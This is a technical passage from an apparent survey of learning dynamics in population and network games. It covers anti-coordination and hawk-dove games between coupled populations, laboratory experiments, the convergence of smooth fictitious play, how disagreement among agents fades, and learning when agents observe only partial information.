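In the simplest anti-coordination game, two players each choose H or T, and each earns 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. If a share $h$ of the opponents plays H, an agent gains $1 - 2h$ by choosing H instead of T. Playing H with probability one half is an interior evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS).

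Within one population, a small deviation $\varepsilon$ from one half changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{ds} = -\Big(1 + \frac{\beta}{2}\Big)\varepsilon,$$

so the even mix is stable at every $\beta$. If too many agents play H, H pays less, and agents move back to T.

Between two populations, each deviation affects the other population:

$$\frac{d\varepsilon_1}{ds} = -\varepsilon_1 - \frac{\beta}{2}\varepsilon_2, \qquad \frac{d\varepsilon_2}{ds} = -\varepsilon_2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\varepsilon_1.$$

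Equal deviations shrink as before, but opposite deviations grow at the rate $-1 + \beta/2$, so the even mix is unstable when $\beta > 2$. If population 1 plays H a little too often, population 2 moves towards T, which makes H even better for population 1. The populations end up specialising. At $\beta = 4$, one plays H with probability 0.98 and the other with probability 0.02, and the average payoff is 0.96, compared with 0.5 at the even mix.

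Now suppose that a share $\kappa$ of each agent's meetings are with the other population and the rest are with its own, and that the agent uses the same strategy in both. Then

$$\frac{d\varepsilon_1}{ds} = -\varepsilon_1 - \frac{\beta}{2}\big[(1-\kappa)\varepsilon_1 + \kappa\,\varepsilon_2\big],$$

and likewise for population 2. Putting $\varepsilon_2 = -\varepsilon_1$ gives a growth rate of $-1 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(2\kappa - 1)$, so the even mix is unstable when

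$$\kappa > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 4$, the populations specialise if $\kappa$, the share of meetings that are with the other population, is more than three quarters. They never specialise if $\kappa$ is one half or less, however large $\beta$ is. At exactly one half, agents of both populations face the same mixture of opponents, so they have no reason to behave differently.

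The same method works for any symmetric game played both within and between two populations. If $\nu$ is an eigenvalue of the response matrix $J$ for one population, then equal deviations have eigenvalue $\nu$ and opposite deviations have eigenvalue $(1-2\kappa)\nu$. When all meetings are between populations, $\kappa = 1$ and opposite deviations have eigenvalue $-\nu$. Rock-paper-scissors with large wins is stable in one population, but between two populations it becomes unstable when $\beta(a-b) > 6$. This fits Selten's 1980 result, cited by Hofbauer and Sandholm, that interior ESSs do not exist when players have separate roles.

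A very small population can also split. Agents never meet themselves, so in a population of $M$ agents who remember only their own opponents, each sees a slightly different group. A population of two is just the two-player game. If some agents deviate upward and others downward, and their deviations sum to zero, the deviations grow when $\beta > 2(M-1)$. Fudenberg and Takahashi simulated this game with $\beta = 7$, so a population of four should split but a population of five should not. With four agents, the simulated beliefs stayed close to a stable state in which two agents expect the first action with probability 0.40 and the other two with probability 0.60. With five or more, the differences shrank, though slowly.

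### Hawks and doves in the laboratory

Hawk-dove is a lopsided anti-coordination game about a contested resource. A hawk takes the resource from a dove, two doves share it, and two hawks fight over it at a cost. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, used these payoffs:

| | Opponent plays hawk | Opponent plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk earns | 0 | 15 |
| Dove earns | 3 | 9 |

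If a share $s$ of the opponents plays hawk, an agent gains $6 - 9s$ by playing hawk instead of dove. This gain is zero in the mixed equilibrium, so two thirds of the agents play hawk. In each of the two pure equilibria, everyone in one population plays hawk and earns 15, and everyone in the other plays dove and earns 3.

Oprea and colleagues ran eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with 10. Each session had 20 two-minute periods. Students could switch actions at any time and continuously earned their average payoff against all their current opponents. They played against everyone else in the session for ten periods and against only the members of the other half for the other ten. They knew that both arrangements existed but not which one was in use.

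With one population, the share of hawks reached two thirds within seconds and stayed there. With two populations, it first jumped to two thirds or above, then fell about halfway towards one half, the share implied by full specialisation. By the end of a period, the shares of hawks in the two groups differed by about 60 percentage points. In the one-population periods, the same groups differed by 23 points, close to the 21 expected by chance. Total earnings ended at 77 per cent of the maximum with two populations and 55 per cent with one.

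Specialisation was incomplete, mainly because between one and two members of the dovish group kept playing hawk. Logit agents would behave similarly, because when the populations are fully specialised, a dove who switches to hawk loses only 3, whereas a hawk who switches to dove loses 6. A second experiment found the same asymmetry, but its designers suggest that some doves may instead have been trying to push play towards the equilibrium that favoured their own group.

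In that experiment, reported in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016) varied $\kappa$ while keeping the payoffs the same. The 144 students were split into six sessions, each with two groups of 12. Every session went through six values of $\kappa$ in random order, for 210 seconds each. Students saw one payoff table for their own group, scaled by $1-\kappa$, and one for the other group, scaled by $\kappa$, and chose a single action for both.

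Without noise, both groups should have two thirds hawks when $\kappa$ is below 1/2 and specialise completely when it is above 2/3. In between, one group should play only hawk while the other mixes. The members of the mixing group are indifferent when two thirds of all their opponents are hawks, so at $\kappa = 0.6$ one sixth of that group should play hawk. (In the symmetric game with payoffs of 1 and 0, this intermediate range disappears.) The table compares the predicted gap between the groups' hawk shares with the gap over the last 60 seconds:

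| $\kappa$ | Gap predicted without noise | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.13 to 0.65, average 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.70 to 0.95 in five sessions, 0.45 in one |
| 1 | 1 | average 0.93 |

Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017), in *Perturbed Best Response Dynamics in a Hawk–Dove Game*, show that logit responses can account for the direction of these deviations. Noise pulls the mixed equilibrium towards one half, and for $\kappa$ of 0.4 or less the average share of hawks was 0.583 instead of two thirds. Noise also raises the value of $\kappa$ at which specialisation begins. If $p$ is the share of hawks at the mixed QRE, the stability calculation for these payoffs gives

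$$\kappa > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{18\,\beta\,p(1-p)}.$$

Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez's estimates of $\beta$ for the six sessions run from 0.85 to 3.21, which puts the threshold between 0.77 and 0.58, with higher $\beta$ giving a lower threshold. At $\kappa = 0.6$, the groups clearly separated in three sessions. The estimated threshold is below 0.6 in two of these, but about 0.74 in the third. The estimates come from the same data, so even the two matches are weak evidence.

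No single $\beta$ fits all the results. The best overall value is 2.51, but a hawk share of 0.583 in the mixed equilibrium implies a $\beta$ of about 0.45, and the average gap of 0.93 at $\kappa = 1$ implies about 0.9.

The students in these experiments could see the current shares of hawks at every moment, so the experiments test whether the mixed equilibrium is stable, not whether people keep a tally of past play. The prediction also depends on how people learn. Arigapudi and Heller show in *Stable mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under best experienced payoff dynamics* that two populations can keep mixing if agents revise their actions based on payoffs from a few trials.

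### Which network proofs allow loops

Hu and colleagues state their theorems for graphs without loops. A loop at population $i$ adds $A_{ii}\mu_i$ to its agents' expected payoffs, and several of the proofs still work with this term included.

In a weighted zero-sum network, let $z_i = x_i - \mu_i$. The contributions of the ordinary edges to the change in $L$ still cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \sum_i \omega_i\, z_i^{\top}A_{ii}z_i - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \omega_i\, z_i^{\top}(\ln x_i - \ln\mu_i).$$

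If every loop game is zero-sum or has an interior evolutionarily stable strategy, $L$ falls until beliefs reach the unique quantal response equilibrium. Under exact play, $L$ shrinks at least exponentially in $s$, so play converges too. The same bound holds for every starting point, so the argument that extended the zero-sum theorem to discrete rounds also applies here.

The potential argument works if every edge and loop game has an exact potential. When both players in a loop game receive the same payoff, the loop adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_i^{\top}A_{ii}\mu_i$ to the network's potential. The factor is one half because a change in the population's play affects both sides of each meeting. In the coupled anti-coordination game, beliefs therefore converge to some QRE at every $\kappa$.

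Loops, which let agents play against their own population, change which equilibria are stable. Without loops, the potential is linear in each population's own strategy, so mixed equilibria are typically saddles. A loop makes the potential quadratic in that population's strategy, so a mixed equilibrium can be a stable maximum. For example, when one population plays the anti-coordination game against itself, the potential is $h(1-h)$, which peaks at the even mix. Swenson and Poor's result that smooth fictitious play usually ends near a pure equilibrium therefore does not carry over to networks with loops.

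The noise condition $\beta\sigma\rho < 4$ also still applies if $\sigma$ covers the loop games and the adjacency matrix has a 1 on its diagonal for each loop. For one population playing a coordination game with payoff 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the condition becomes $\beta < 2$, and the even mix loses stability at exactly $\beta = 2$.

When agents also play against their own population (a loop in the network), proofs that merge populations into a two-player game no longer work, and the convergence theorem for two players with two actions each becomes false. Suppose population 1 wants to match population 2, and population 2 wants to differ from population 1. As in matching pennies, an agent gains 1 for getting the outcome it wants and loses 1 otherwise. Agents also earn 1 for matching a member of their own population. In the only equilibrium, both populations play heads half the time.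 But with exact best responses, the two populations' shares of heads approach a cycle through (0.7, 0.9), (0.9, 0.3), (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7) from every start except the equilibrium. Each leg of the cycle triples the length of the record of past play. With smooth responses, the equilibrium is unstable when $\beta > 2$, whereas without the loops it is stable at every $\beta$.

For loops outside the convergent classes, the existing classifications cover only two populations with two actions each. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) find ten regions with different sets of stable outcomes when agents play a symmetric game both within and between populations. Laboratory tests of 48 variants largely agreed with the theory but showed systematic deviations. Martínez Martínez (2016), in *Three essays on equilibrium selection with coupled populations*, allows the game within a population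 to differ from the game between populations. This gives up to 21 scenarios under noiseless dynamics, but noisy responses reduce them to four families.

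## Do members of one population end up with the same beliefs?

The convergence proofs for smooth play assumed that everyone with a belief about a population has the same belief. Agents who start with different beliefs come to agree if they all see the same averages, whatever the game and the graph. This lets the theorems for single players carry over to populations. But until the agents agree, their different beliefs change how they play on average and can determine which equilibrium they reach.

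### Why beliefs draw together

After $t$ rounds, agent $k$'s belief about population $j$ is

$$\mu^k(t) = \frac{\lambda\,\mu^k(0) + \text{sum of the averages observed so far}}{\lambda + t}.$$

The sum is the same for every agent who watches population $j$, so the difference between two agents' beliefs after $t$ rounds is $\lambda/(\lambda+t)$ times the initial difference. With $\lambda = 10$, agents who start with beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8 are 0.06 apart after 90 rounds. Every gap is then a tenth of its original size, so the variance of beliefs is 1 per cent of what it was.

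In continuous time, Hu and colleagues find that the variance falls to

$$\left(\frac{\lambda+1}{\lambda+t+1}\right)^2$$

of its initial value. For $\lambda = 10$ and $t = 90$ this is $(11/101)^2$, or about 1.2 per cent. The small discrepancy comes from the extra 1 in the denominator of their belief equation. It matters more when $\lambda$ is small. If $\lambda = 0$, the first observation erases all differences in discrete rounds, but the formula still leaves a quarter of the variance after one unit of time.

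This calculation doesn't use the payoffs, so agents reach agreement even if their interests conflict and even if their beliefs never settle. In the ring of three populations with one mismatch, for example, beliefs can cycle when $\beta$ is above 2, and the agents then come to share a belief that keeps cycling. Agreement doesn't require everyone to have the same $\lambda$ either, because each agent's initial belief loses its influence as the tally grows.

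Seeing the same averages is essential. In the earlier version of their paper, Hu and colleagues give the example of two populations, one containing agents A and C and the other B and D. If A and B learn only from each other, and so do C and D, the two pairs may never agree. (The next section deals with agents who see only their own matches.)

Agents who have the same payoffs and the same beliefs about all their neighbours play the same mixed strategy. So if H makes up half of a population's play in the long run, every agent plays H half the time, rather than half the agents always playing H and the rest always playing T. Agents in different populations may play differently, since they have different payoffs and neighbours.

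### How the whole distribution moves

To follow disagreement over time, Hu and colleagues use a density $p(\mu_i, t)$, which gives the share of agents with each belief $\mu_i$ about population $i$. They assume that the initial density is smooth and puts no agents at the extremes. It then follows a continuity equation:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = -\nabla\cdot\left(p\;\frac{\bar{x}_i - \mu_i}{\lambda+t+1}\right).$$

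With two actions, a belief is a single number and $\nabla\cdot$ is an ordinary derivative. The fraction is the speed at which a belief moves toward population $i$'s average play $\bar{x}_i$. Multiplying it by $p$ gives the flow of agents past that belief. The density at a belief falls when more agents flow out than in. The same kind of equation describes a fluid whose total mass stays constant.

Hu and colleagues solve this continuity equation numerically because such equations have no general solution. Here, however, all beliefs move the same fraction of the way toward a common target at any moment, so the distribution keeps its shape while it shrinks and shifts. An agent who starts at a distance $d$ from the mean belief is at a distance $d(\lambda+1)/(\lambda+t+1)$ at time $t$, so only the path of the mean remains to be found.

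The mean belief also moves toward average play:

$$\frac{d\bar{\mu}_i}{dt} = \frac{\bar{x}_i - \bar{\mu}_i}{\lambda+t+1}.$$

This equation is exact, but $\bar{x}_i$ depends on the whole distribution of beliefs, because the average of many responses is generally different from the response to the average belief. Suppose population $i$ has two actions and one neighbour, $j$, which also has two actions. Let $f_i$ be the logit response and $\sigma_j^2$ the initial variance of beliefs about $j$. Expanding $f_i$ around the mean belief and keeping terms up to the variance gives, on the clock $s$ started at zero,

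$$\frac{d\bar{\mu}_i}{ds} \approx f_i(\bar{\mu}_j) - \bar{\mu}_i + \frac{1}{2} f_i''(\bar{\mu}_j)\,\sigma_j^2\,e^{-2s}.$$

The first two terms are the equation for agents who share a belief. The last term is the effect of disagreement, which shrinks as beliefs converge.

When a population has several neighbours, Hu and colleagues add a variance term for each. This assumes that an agent's beliefs about different neighbours are independent, which need not be true at the start, since an agent who is optimistic about one neighbour may be optimistic about all of them. Their formula also leaves out the covariances between beliefs about different actions of the same population, which cannot all be zero because the beliefs sum to one. These omissions affect the early path of the mean but not whether agents end up agreeing, because covariances shrink at the same rate as variances.

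The equation also drops the higher moments of the distribution, such as skewness. Hu and colleagues argue that these have little influence, partly because beliefs lie between 0 and 1. But each further derivative of the logit response brings in another factor of $\beta$, so the approximation is good only if the spread of beliefs, multiplied by $\beta$ and by the relevant payoff differences, is small.

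### From single players to populations

As disagreement fades, the equation for the mean approaches the one for single players, $d\mu_i/ds = x_i - \mu_i$. This makes the system asymptotically autonomous, meaning that its equation changes over time but approaches a fixed one. Such a system doesn't always behave like the fixed equation it approaches. Even a fading disturbance might repeatedly move the path from one rest point to another and back.

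Hu and colleagues use a 1992 theorem of Thieme to deal with this. It has three conditions:

- The rest points of the limit equation are isolated.
- Every path of the limit equation has a rest point among its limit points.
- The path of the original system stays in a bounded region.

The original path then either converges to one of these rest points or approaches a closed chain of them. A weighted zero-sum network has only one quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which attracts every path of the limit equation, so a closed chain is impossible. In an exact potential network, the potential plus entropy rises along every path between rest points, so these paths cannot form a closed chain. Mean play therefore converges to a QRE in both cases. Each agent's play does too, because disagreement disappears.

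Hu and colleagues apply the theorem to the approximate equation, but the approximation is unnecessary. The logit response has bounded second derivatives, so average play differs from the response to the mean belief by at most a constant times the variance of beliefs. That variance decays as $e^{-2s}$ regardless of the higher moments, so the exact equation has the same limit.

For zero-sum networks the earlier Lyapunov argument also works directly. Evaluate $L$ at the mean beliefs. Disagreement adds at most $Ke^{-2s}$ to its rate of change, for some constant $K$, so

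$$\frac{dL}{ds} \le -L + Ke^{-2s}, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad L(s) \le \big(L(0)+K\big)e^{-s}.$$

$K$ is finite because logit agents always play every action with some minimum probability, which keeps mean beliefs away from zero, where the slope of the entropy is infinite. Disagreement can delay convergence but does not lower its exponential rate. In an exact potential network, disagreement can make the potential plus entropy fall for a while, but by no more than $K/2$ in total. Subtracting $\tfrac{K}{2}e^{-2s}$ gives a function that never falls. Convergence therefore carries over to populations on every graph, although Hu and colleagues state it only for stars.

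### A stag hunt in which disagreement decides the outcome

If a network has several QREs, the results above don't determine which one the agents reach. Hu and colleagues study this in a stag hunt between two populations, with the same payoffs as earlier. Two agents get 4 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 2 and the stag hunter gets 0. In both populations, agents initially expect hare with probability 0.7 on average, and $\lambda = \beta = 10$.

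In one version, initial beliefs follow a Beta(14, 6) distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.10. In the other, they follow a Beta(280, 120) distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Hu and colleagues solved the continuity equation for both and ran simulations with 1,000 agents in each population. The agents ended up hunting stag with the wide distribution and hare with the narrow one, although hunting hare has a quarter of the payoff.

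An agent who expects hare with probability $h$ gains $3h - 2$ by hunting hare instead of stag, so stag is better whenever $h$ is below 2/3. The logit formula then gives the average play in the first round:

| Initial beliefs in hare | Agents with a belief below 2/3 | Average probability of hunting hare |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.7 for everyone | none | 0.73 |
| Beta(280, 120) | 7 per cent | 0.71 |
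| Beta(14, 6) | 35 per cent | 0.63 |

In the first two rows, agents see more hare hunting than they expected, so the mean belief in hare rises. In the third row they see less, so it falls. The spread has this effect because the logit response flattens near 0 and 1. Agents with a belief of 0.8 hunt hare 98 per cent of the time, so agents with higher beliefs can add little to the average, but agents with a belief of 0.6 hunt hare only 12 per cent of the time, which lowers the average much more. More generally, a symmetric spread of beliefs pulls average play toward one half, much as a lower $\beta$ would.

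The mean belief starts very close to the point where the outcome changes. If everyone shares a belief, they end up hunting hare when it is above 0.694 and stag when it is below. With the wide distribution, one round of learning lowers the mean to 0.693. Solving the exact equation for the mean shows that, at a starting mean of 0.7, a standard deviation of about 0.04 is enough to change the outcome. A standard deviation of 0.10 raises the cut-off from 0.694 to about 0.72, so this much disagreement changes the outcome only when the starting mean is in that narrow range.

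Hu and colleagues also used the approximate equation to map the outcome for a wide range of starting means. As they raised the variance from 0 to 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, more starting points led to stag. However, the approximation can greatly exaggerate the effect of disagreement. For the Beta(14, 6) distribution, keeping only the variance term gives an average probability of hunting hare of 0.32, compared with the true 0.63. Some points on the map are also impossible, because beliefs between 0 and 1 can't have a variance of 0.1 if their mean is above 0.89 or below 0.11. The direction of the effect agrees with the exact calculation, but the sizes of the regions on the map are unreliable.

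Disagreement may also delay coordination without changing the equilibrium that the populations reach. Suppose half the agents in each population are initially certain that the others will hunt hare, and the rest are certain that they will hunt stag. With exact best responses and $\lambda = 10$, half the agents hunt hare at first and half hunt stag. The agents who were certain of hare take 20 rounds to lower that belief to 2/3, after which everyone hunts stag. If all the agents had started with a belief of one half, they would have hunted stag from the first round.

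### Does disagreement favour the better equilibrium?

Hu and colleagues conclude that initial disagreement helps agents reach the equilibrium with the higher payoffs. That equilibrium, hunting stag, is also risk dominant, so this experiment cannot show which of the two properties matters. The paper describes hunting hare as the risk-dominant equilibrium, but in a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the one with the higher average payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either. Here that average is 2 for stag and 1.5 for hare.

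In the other stag hunt from earlier, which Hu, Hu and colleagues simulated, players get 10 each if both hunt stag and 5 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets 1. Against an opponent equally likely to hunt either, the expected payoff is 5.5 for stag and 6.5 for hare, so hare is risk dominant here, although both players still get more when both hunt stag.

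An agent who expects stag with probability $q$ gains $6q - 4$ by hunting stag. At $\beta = 5$, the logit response depends on $5(6q-4) = 30q - 20$. In the first game, at $\beta = 10$, it depended on $10(3h-2) = 30h - 20$. The two games therefore mirror each other exactly, with belief in stag replacing belief in hare. If beliefs in stag follow the wide Beta(14, 6) distribution, the agents end up hunting hare and earn about 5 each. If they follow the narrow Beta(280, 120) distribution, the agents end up hunting stag and earn about 10 each.

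In both games, disagreement favours the risk-dominant equilibrium because it pulls average play toward one half, where the risk-dominant action is the best response. Deliberately increasing disagreement would help in the first game but do harm in the second.

Lopsided disagreement can have the opposite effect. In the first game, with $\beta = 10$, suppose nine tenths of the agents expect hare with probability 0.72 and the rest expect it with probability 0.1. The mean belief is 0.658, which would lead to stag if everyone shared it. But the majority hunt hare 83 per cent of the time, so the average probability of hunting hare is 0.75. Because this is above the mean belief, the mean rises, and eventually everyone hunts hare. If half the agents instead start at 0.844 and half at 0.472, the mean and variance are the same but everyone ends up hunting stag.

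In their earlier version, Hu and colleagues report that they never saw the third or higher moments change the long-run outcome in their experiments. This example shows that skewness can do so. (It puts all agents at two exact beliefs, whereas their model assumes a smooth density, but spreading each group slightly would not change the outcome.)

### Learning rules that preserve differences

Differences also disappear under smooth regret matching, which applies the logit rule to average regrets. Hu, Hu and colleagues prove that the variance of regrets falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, where time $t$ starts at 1. In one of their simulations, with two populations of 100 agents each, every agent had practically the same regrets by round 14. As with beliefs, this happens because everyone adds the same comparison between actions to their average, and the starting values count for less and less.

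They state that agents will also come to play alike under any rule that turns regrets into choices. This is too broad. In the original version of regret matching, agents choose each action with a probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero. Suppose both actions always earn the same. One agent starts with regrets of 2 and 1 and another with 1 and 2, so they play the first action with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. All new regrets are zero, so each agent's average regrets shrink toward zero, but their ratio never changes, and the two agents keep playing differently even as their regrets converge. Logit agents would come to play alike, because their choices depend on the difference between regrets, not the ratio.

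Cross learning can preserve differences in behaviour even more directly. Lahkar and Seymour (2013), in *Reinforcement learning in population games*, describe a population that uses this rule by a continuity equation for the distribution of mixed strategies. An agent has no beliefs about others. After each round, it raises the probability of the action it has just played, by an amount proportional to the payoff, and lowers the probabilities of the rest. With two actions, where $x$ is the probability of the first and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the payoffs, the expected change is

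$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(r_1-r_2), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x}{1-x} = r_1 - r_2.$$

Any initial gap between Cross learners' log-odds is permanent, because their log-odds depend on the sum of past payoffs and change by the same amount for everyone in the population. A logit player's log-odds depend on an average of past payoffs, so the starting point matters less over time.

For example, suppose agents in one population earn more by choosing differently from one another. Half of them play H with probability 0.2 and the other half with probability 0.8. H makes up half of all play, so both actions earn the same and neither group tends to change. By contrast, smooth fictitious players would all end up playing H half the time.

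Cross learners come to behave alike if one action keeps earning more. In *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020) show this for a public goods game in which defecting always pays 0.5 more than cooperating, and every learner's probability of defecting approaches 1. They also note that a Cross learner who plays an action with probability 0 or 1 never changes, so the population has countless steady states.

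Whether differences between agents persist under Q-learning depends on the version of the rule. Hu, Hu and colleagues say that they generally do, and the work they cite includes the continuity-equation model in *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games*, by Hu, Leung and colleagues. In the version that Hussain and colleagues use, agents update the score of every action in each round. If everyone faces the same payoffs and has the same learning rate $\alpha$, every gap between agents' scores is multiplied by $1-\alpha$ each round. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the gaps fall below 1 per cent of their original size after 44 rounds. Gaps between the beliefs of fictitious players with $\lambda = 10$ take 990 rounds to shrink to 1 per cent.

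In the version that Hu, Leung and colleagues study in their 2020 paper, agents update only the score of the action they have just played. On average, the score $Q_a$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dQ_a}{dt} = \alpha\,x_a\,(r_a - Q_a),$$

where $x_a$ is the probability of playing $a$. Agents who underrate an action rarely try it and so are slow to correct their mistake. If there are two actions and an agent's score for one is lower by 1, at $\beta = 10$ it plays that action about once in 22,000 rounds. If payoffs settle down, this equation eventually brings all agents to the same scores, but the differences may outlast any realistic period of play. Chance can also create new differences, because agents who start with identical scores may try different actions.

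## What if agents cannot see how a neighbouring population plays on average?

Hu and colleagues assume that every agent learns the exact average play of every neighbouring population after each round. In practice, people often know only how their own opponents behaved, a total over several groups, or what others tell them. Much of the theory still holds as long as each agent's errors about the averages eventually vanish.

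### Agents who see only the opponents they meet

Fudenberg and Takahashi start with two populations of $M$ agents each. In every round, each agent meets a random member of the other population and sees only what that opponent does. Agent $k$ then adds one unit to its tally for that action, as in Brown's rule. If $o^k$ is a list with a 1 for the action the agent saw and 0 for every other action, its belief changes by

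$$\mu^k(t+1) - \mu^k(t) = \frac{o^k(t+1) - \mu^k(t)}{\lambda_k + t + 1}.$$

Agents choose a smooth response to their beliefs, such as logit, and their initial weights $\lambda_k$ may differ.

Members of one population now collect different samples, so their beliefs can differ by chance. Suppose the other population plays H half the time and $\lambda = 10$. The beliefs of two agents who started with the same belief then typically differ by about 0.07 after 90 rounds and 0.02 after 990. These chance differences shrink like $1/\sqrt{t}$, more slowly than initial differences, which shrink like $1/t$.

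The agents still come to agree with probability one. To prove this, Fudenberg and Takahashi write each observation as its expected value plus noise. The expected value is the other population's average play $\bar{x}$, which is the same for everyone in the population. The noise has mean zero whatever happened before, and the observation in round $t$ moves a belief by only about $1/t$. By a theorem of Benaïm, the noise then drops out of the long-run analysis, which leaves

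$$\frac{d\mu^k}{ds} = \bar{x} - \mu^k .$$

Agents who see averages follow the same equation, so gaps between beliefs again shrink like $e^{-s}$. Once the agents agree, the possible long-run outcomes are those of a game with one player in each role. Beliefs converge to a QRE in zero-sum games, and in potential games without degenerate QREs. The probability that they converge to an unstable QRE is zero. If single players would cycle, the agents end up with a shared belief that cycles.

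Agreement depends on long memory. Suppose agents in an anti-coordination game respond only to their last opponent's action. If $k$ of them play A in one round, exactly $k$ agents see A and play B in the next. The population then alternates for ever between $k$ agents playing A and $k$ agents playing B, and its members never behave alike.

The members of a population may also differ in $\beta$. Fudenberg and Takahashi show that an average of logit responses with different $\beta$ maximises expected payoff plus some other strictly concave function, although it is not a logit response. The convergence theorems for zero-sum and potential games allow such functions. It is an open question whether averaging also preserves the known conditions for the stability of a particular equilibrium when there are three or more actions.

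### From two populations to a graph

Fudenberg and Takahashi's proof needs little change to cover several populations on a graph, a case they do not consider. Suppose that in every round each agent meets one random member of every neighbouring population. The agent then bases its belief about each neighbouring population on a separate random sample. These samples may be correlated, for instance because agents from two populations meet the same opponent, but this does not matter because the noise in each belief still has mean zero.

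The expected observation matters more. All agents who watch population $j$ must sample from the same distribution, which they do if they are equally likely to meet any of its members. Otherwise disagreement can last, as it did for the two pairs who learned only from each other.

Agents may meet some neighbouring populations more often than others. Suppose an agent meets population 1 in every round but population 3 in only a quarter of rounds. Its tally for population 3 grows a quarter as fast, so each observation moves its belief about population 3 about four times as far. Over time, both beliefs move at the same rate on the clock $s$, provided the meeting frequencies stay fixed.

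With random meetings of this kind, the noiseless equation on the graph is the same as in the previous section, and agents who watch the same population come to hold the same beliefs about it. In a weighted zero-sum network, every path of this equation leads to the unique QRE, so beliefs converge to it with probability one. In an exact potential network, beliefs approach the set of QREs. Both results hold on any graph without loops, even for small populations.

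### When agents draw their opponents from different groups

Population size matters again if agents meet members of their own population, because any two of the $M$ agents then face slightly different opponents. Fudenberg and Takahashi prove that beliefs still become alike if

$$M > K + 1,$$

where $K$ is the steepest slope of the smooth response: a difference of $d$ in beliefs changes the response by at most $Kd$. In the anti-coordination game with payoffs of 1 and 0, $K = \beta/2$, so the condition becomes $\beta < 2(M-1)$, which matches the earlier threshold for a split.

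If agents play exact best responses, a population can stay split between two actions however large it is. Suppose 1,000 agents play this game, half always playing A and half always playing B. Each agent who plays A meets 499 others who play A and 500 who play B, so A is its best response. For agents who play B, the numbers are reversed and B is the best response. The two groups can therefore keep playing opposite actions for ever, although their beliefs differ by only 1/999.

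In another version of the model, two agents at a time play the game, and some pairs meet more often than others. Fudenberg and Takahashi describe this as a first analysis of smooth fictitious play on networks. The vertices of their network are individual agents, and each agent keeps a single belief about whoever it meets next. Let $q_{ik}$ be the probability that agent $i$'s next opponent is $k$. Beliefs become alike if $K\Delta < 1$, where

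$$\Delta = \max_{i,j}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |q_{ik} - q_{jk}|$$

measures how much two agents' opponents can differ. With uniform matching, $\Delta = 1/(M-1)$, which gives the previous condition.

This condition is very restrictive on sparse networks. If two agents have no possible opponent in common, $\Delta = 1$, so the condition requires $K < 1$. The smooth response then has only one fixed point, and agents agree because there is only one equilibrium to reach.

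Disagreement can persist when $K$ is larger. Suppose eight agents in a ring each meet their two neighbours equally often and play a coordination game with payoff 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. At $\beta = 7$, one stable state has three adjacent agents playing H at least 97 per cent of the time, the three opposite them playing T just as often, and the two in between playing each action half the time. The agents have the same payoffs but different opponents, much like the vertices of a network game.

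The theorems also do not determine which equilibrium agents reach when there are several. For two of their models, Fudenberg and Takahashi prove that every attractor of the noiseless equation has a positive chance of being the outcome. They could not extend this proof to the version in which some agents play more often than others, so they simulated that version.

In the simulation, four agents played the coordination game with uniform matching and $\beta = 7$. Three started with one imagined observation of A, and the fourth with several of B. When the fourth agent had three or four imagined observations, everyone usually settled on A. With about 15, A and B were equally likely to win, and with more, B usually won. When everybody could see every match, the fourth agent needed about 30 to have the same effect, because its opponents also saw what other pairs did and its own play made up less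 of their evidence.

### Agents who see only totals

A driver may know how many cars took each road without knowing who drove them. In Kara and Başar's aggregate fictitious play, each player records lists of counts. If $n(t)$ is the list of how many others chose each action in round $t$, the player's belief $m$ gives the share of past rounds in which each possible list occurred:

$$m(t+1) = m(t) + \frac{1}{t+1}\big[\mathbf{1}_{n(t+1)} - m(t)\big].$$

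Here $\mathbf{1}_{n}$ puts a 1 on the list $n$ and 0 on all other lists. The player chooses a best response to $m$.

When payoffs add up over pairs, each action has the same expected payoff whether it is calculated from counts or from separate tallies. If aggregate and ordinary fictitious play start from the same record and break ties the same way, they therefore choose the same action in every round, so the aggregate rule also converges in zero-sum and potential networks.

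However, the theorem covers only anonymous games, in which every opponent counts equally. The payoff graph must therefore be complete, although payoffs may differ between players. The same argument works on any graph for a player who plays the same edge game with all its neighbours and sees how many of them choose each action. Such a player can keep an even simpler record, the average number of neighbours choosing each action, because only this affects its expected payoffs.

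Totals are not enough if a player wants different things from different neighbours. The middle agent in the earlier row of three wants to match population 1 and mismatch population 3. If it learns only that one neighbour played H and the other T, it cannot tell whether H would have earned 2 or 0. It would need a separate total for each kind of neighbour.

The two rules can also choose differently when a player's payoff is not the sum of payoffs from separate pairwise games. Suppose a player has two opponents, and action B always earns 1, while action A earns 3 if exactly one opponent chooses A and nothing otherwise. So far, the opponents have always chosen the same action as each other, A half the time and B half the time.

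| Record | Chance that exactly one opponent chooses A | Expected payoff of A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 0 | 0 | B |
| Separate tallies | 1/2 | 1.5 | A |

If A instead earned 1 for each opponent who chose A, its expected payoff would be 1 under both records. In games like the one in the table, counts keep information about correlation that separate tallies lose. Kara and Başar leave open whether counting can lead to convergence in some of these games where ordinary fictitious play does not converge.

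### Who plays and who talks

Agents can also exchange messages to learn about players they never observe. The model then has two graphs, a payoff graph that shows whose actions affect each agent and a communication graph that shows who can exchange information. Two agents linked in one graph need not be linked in the other.

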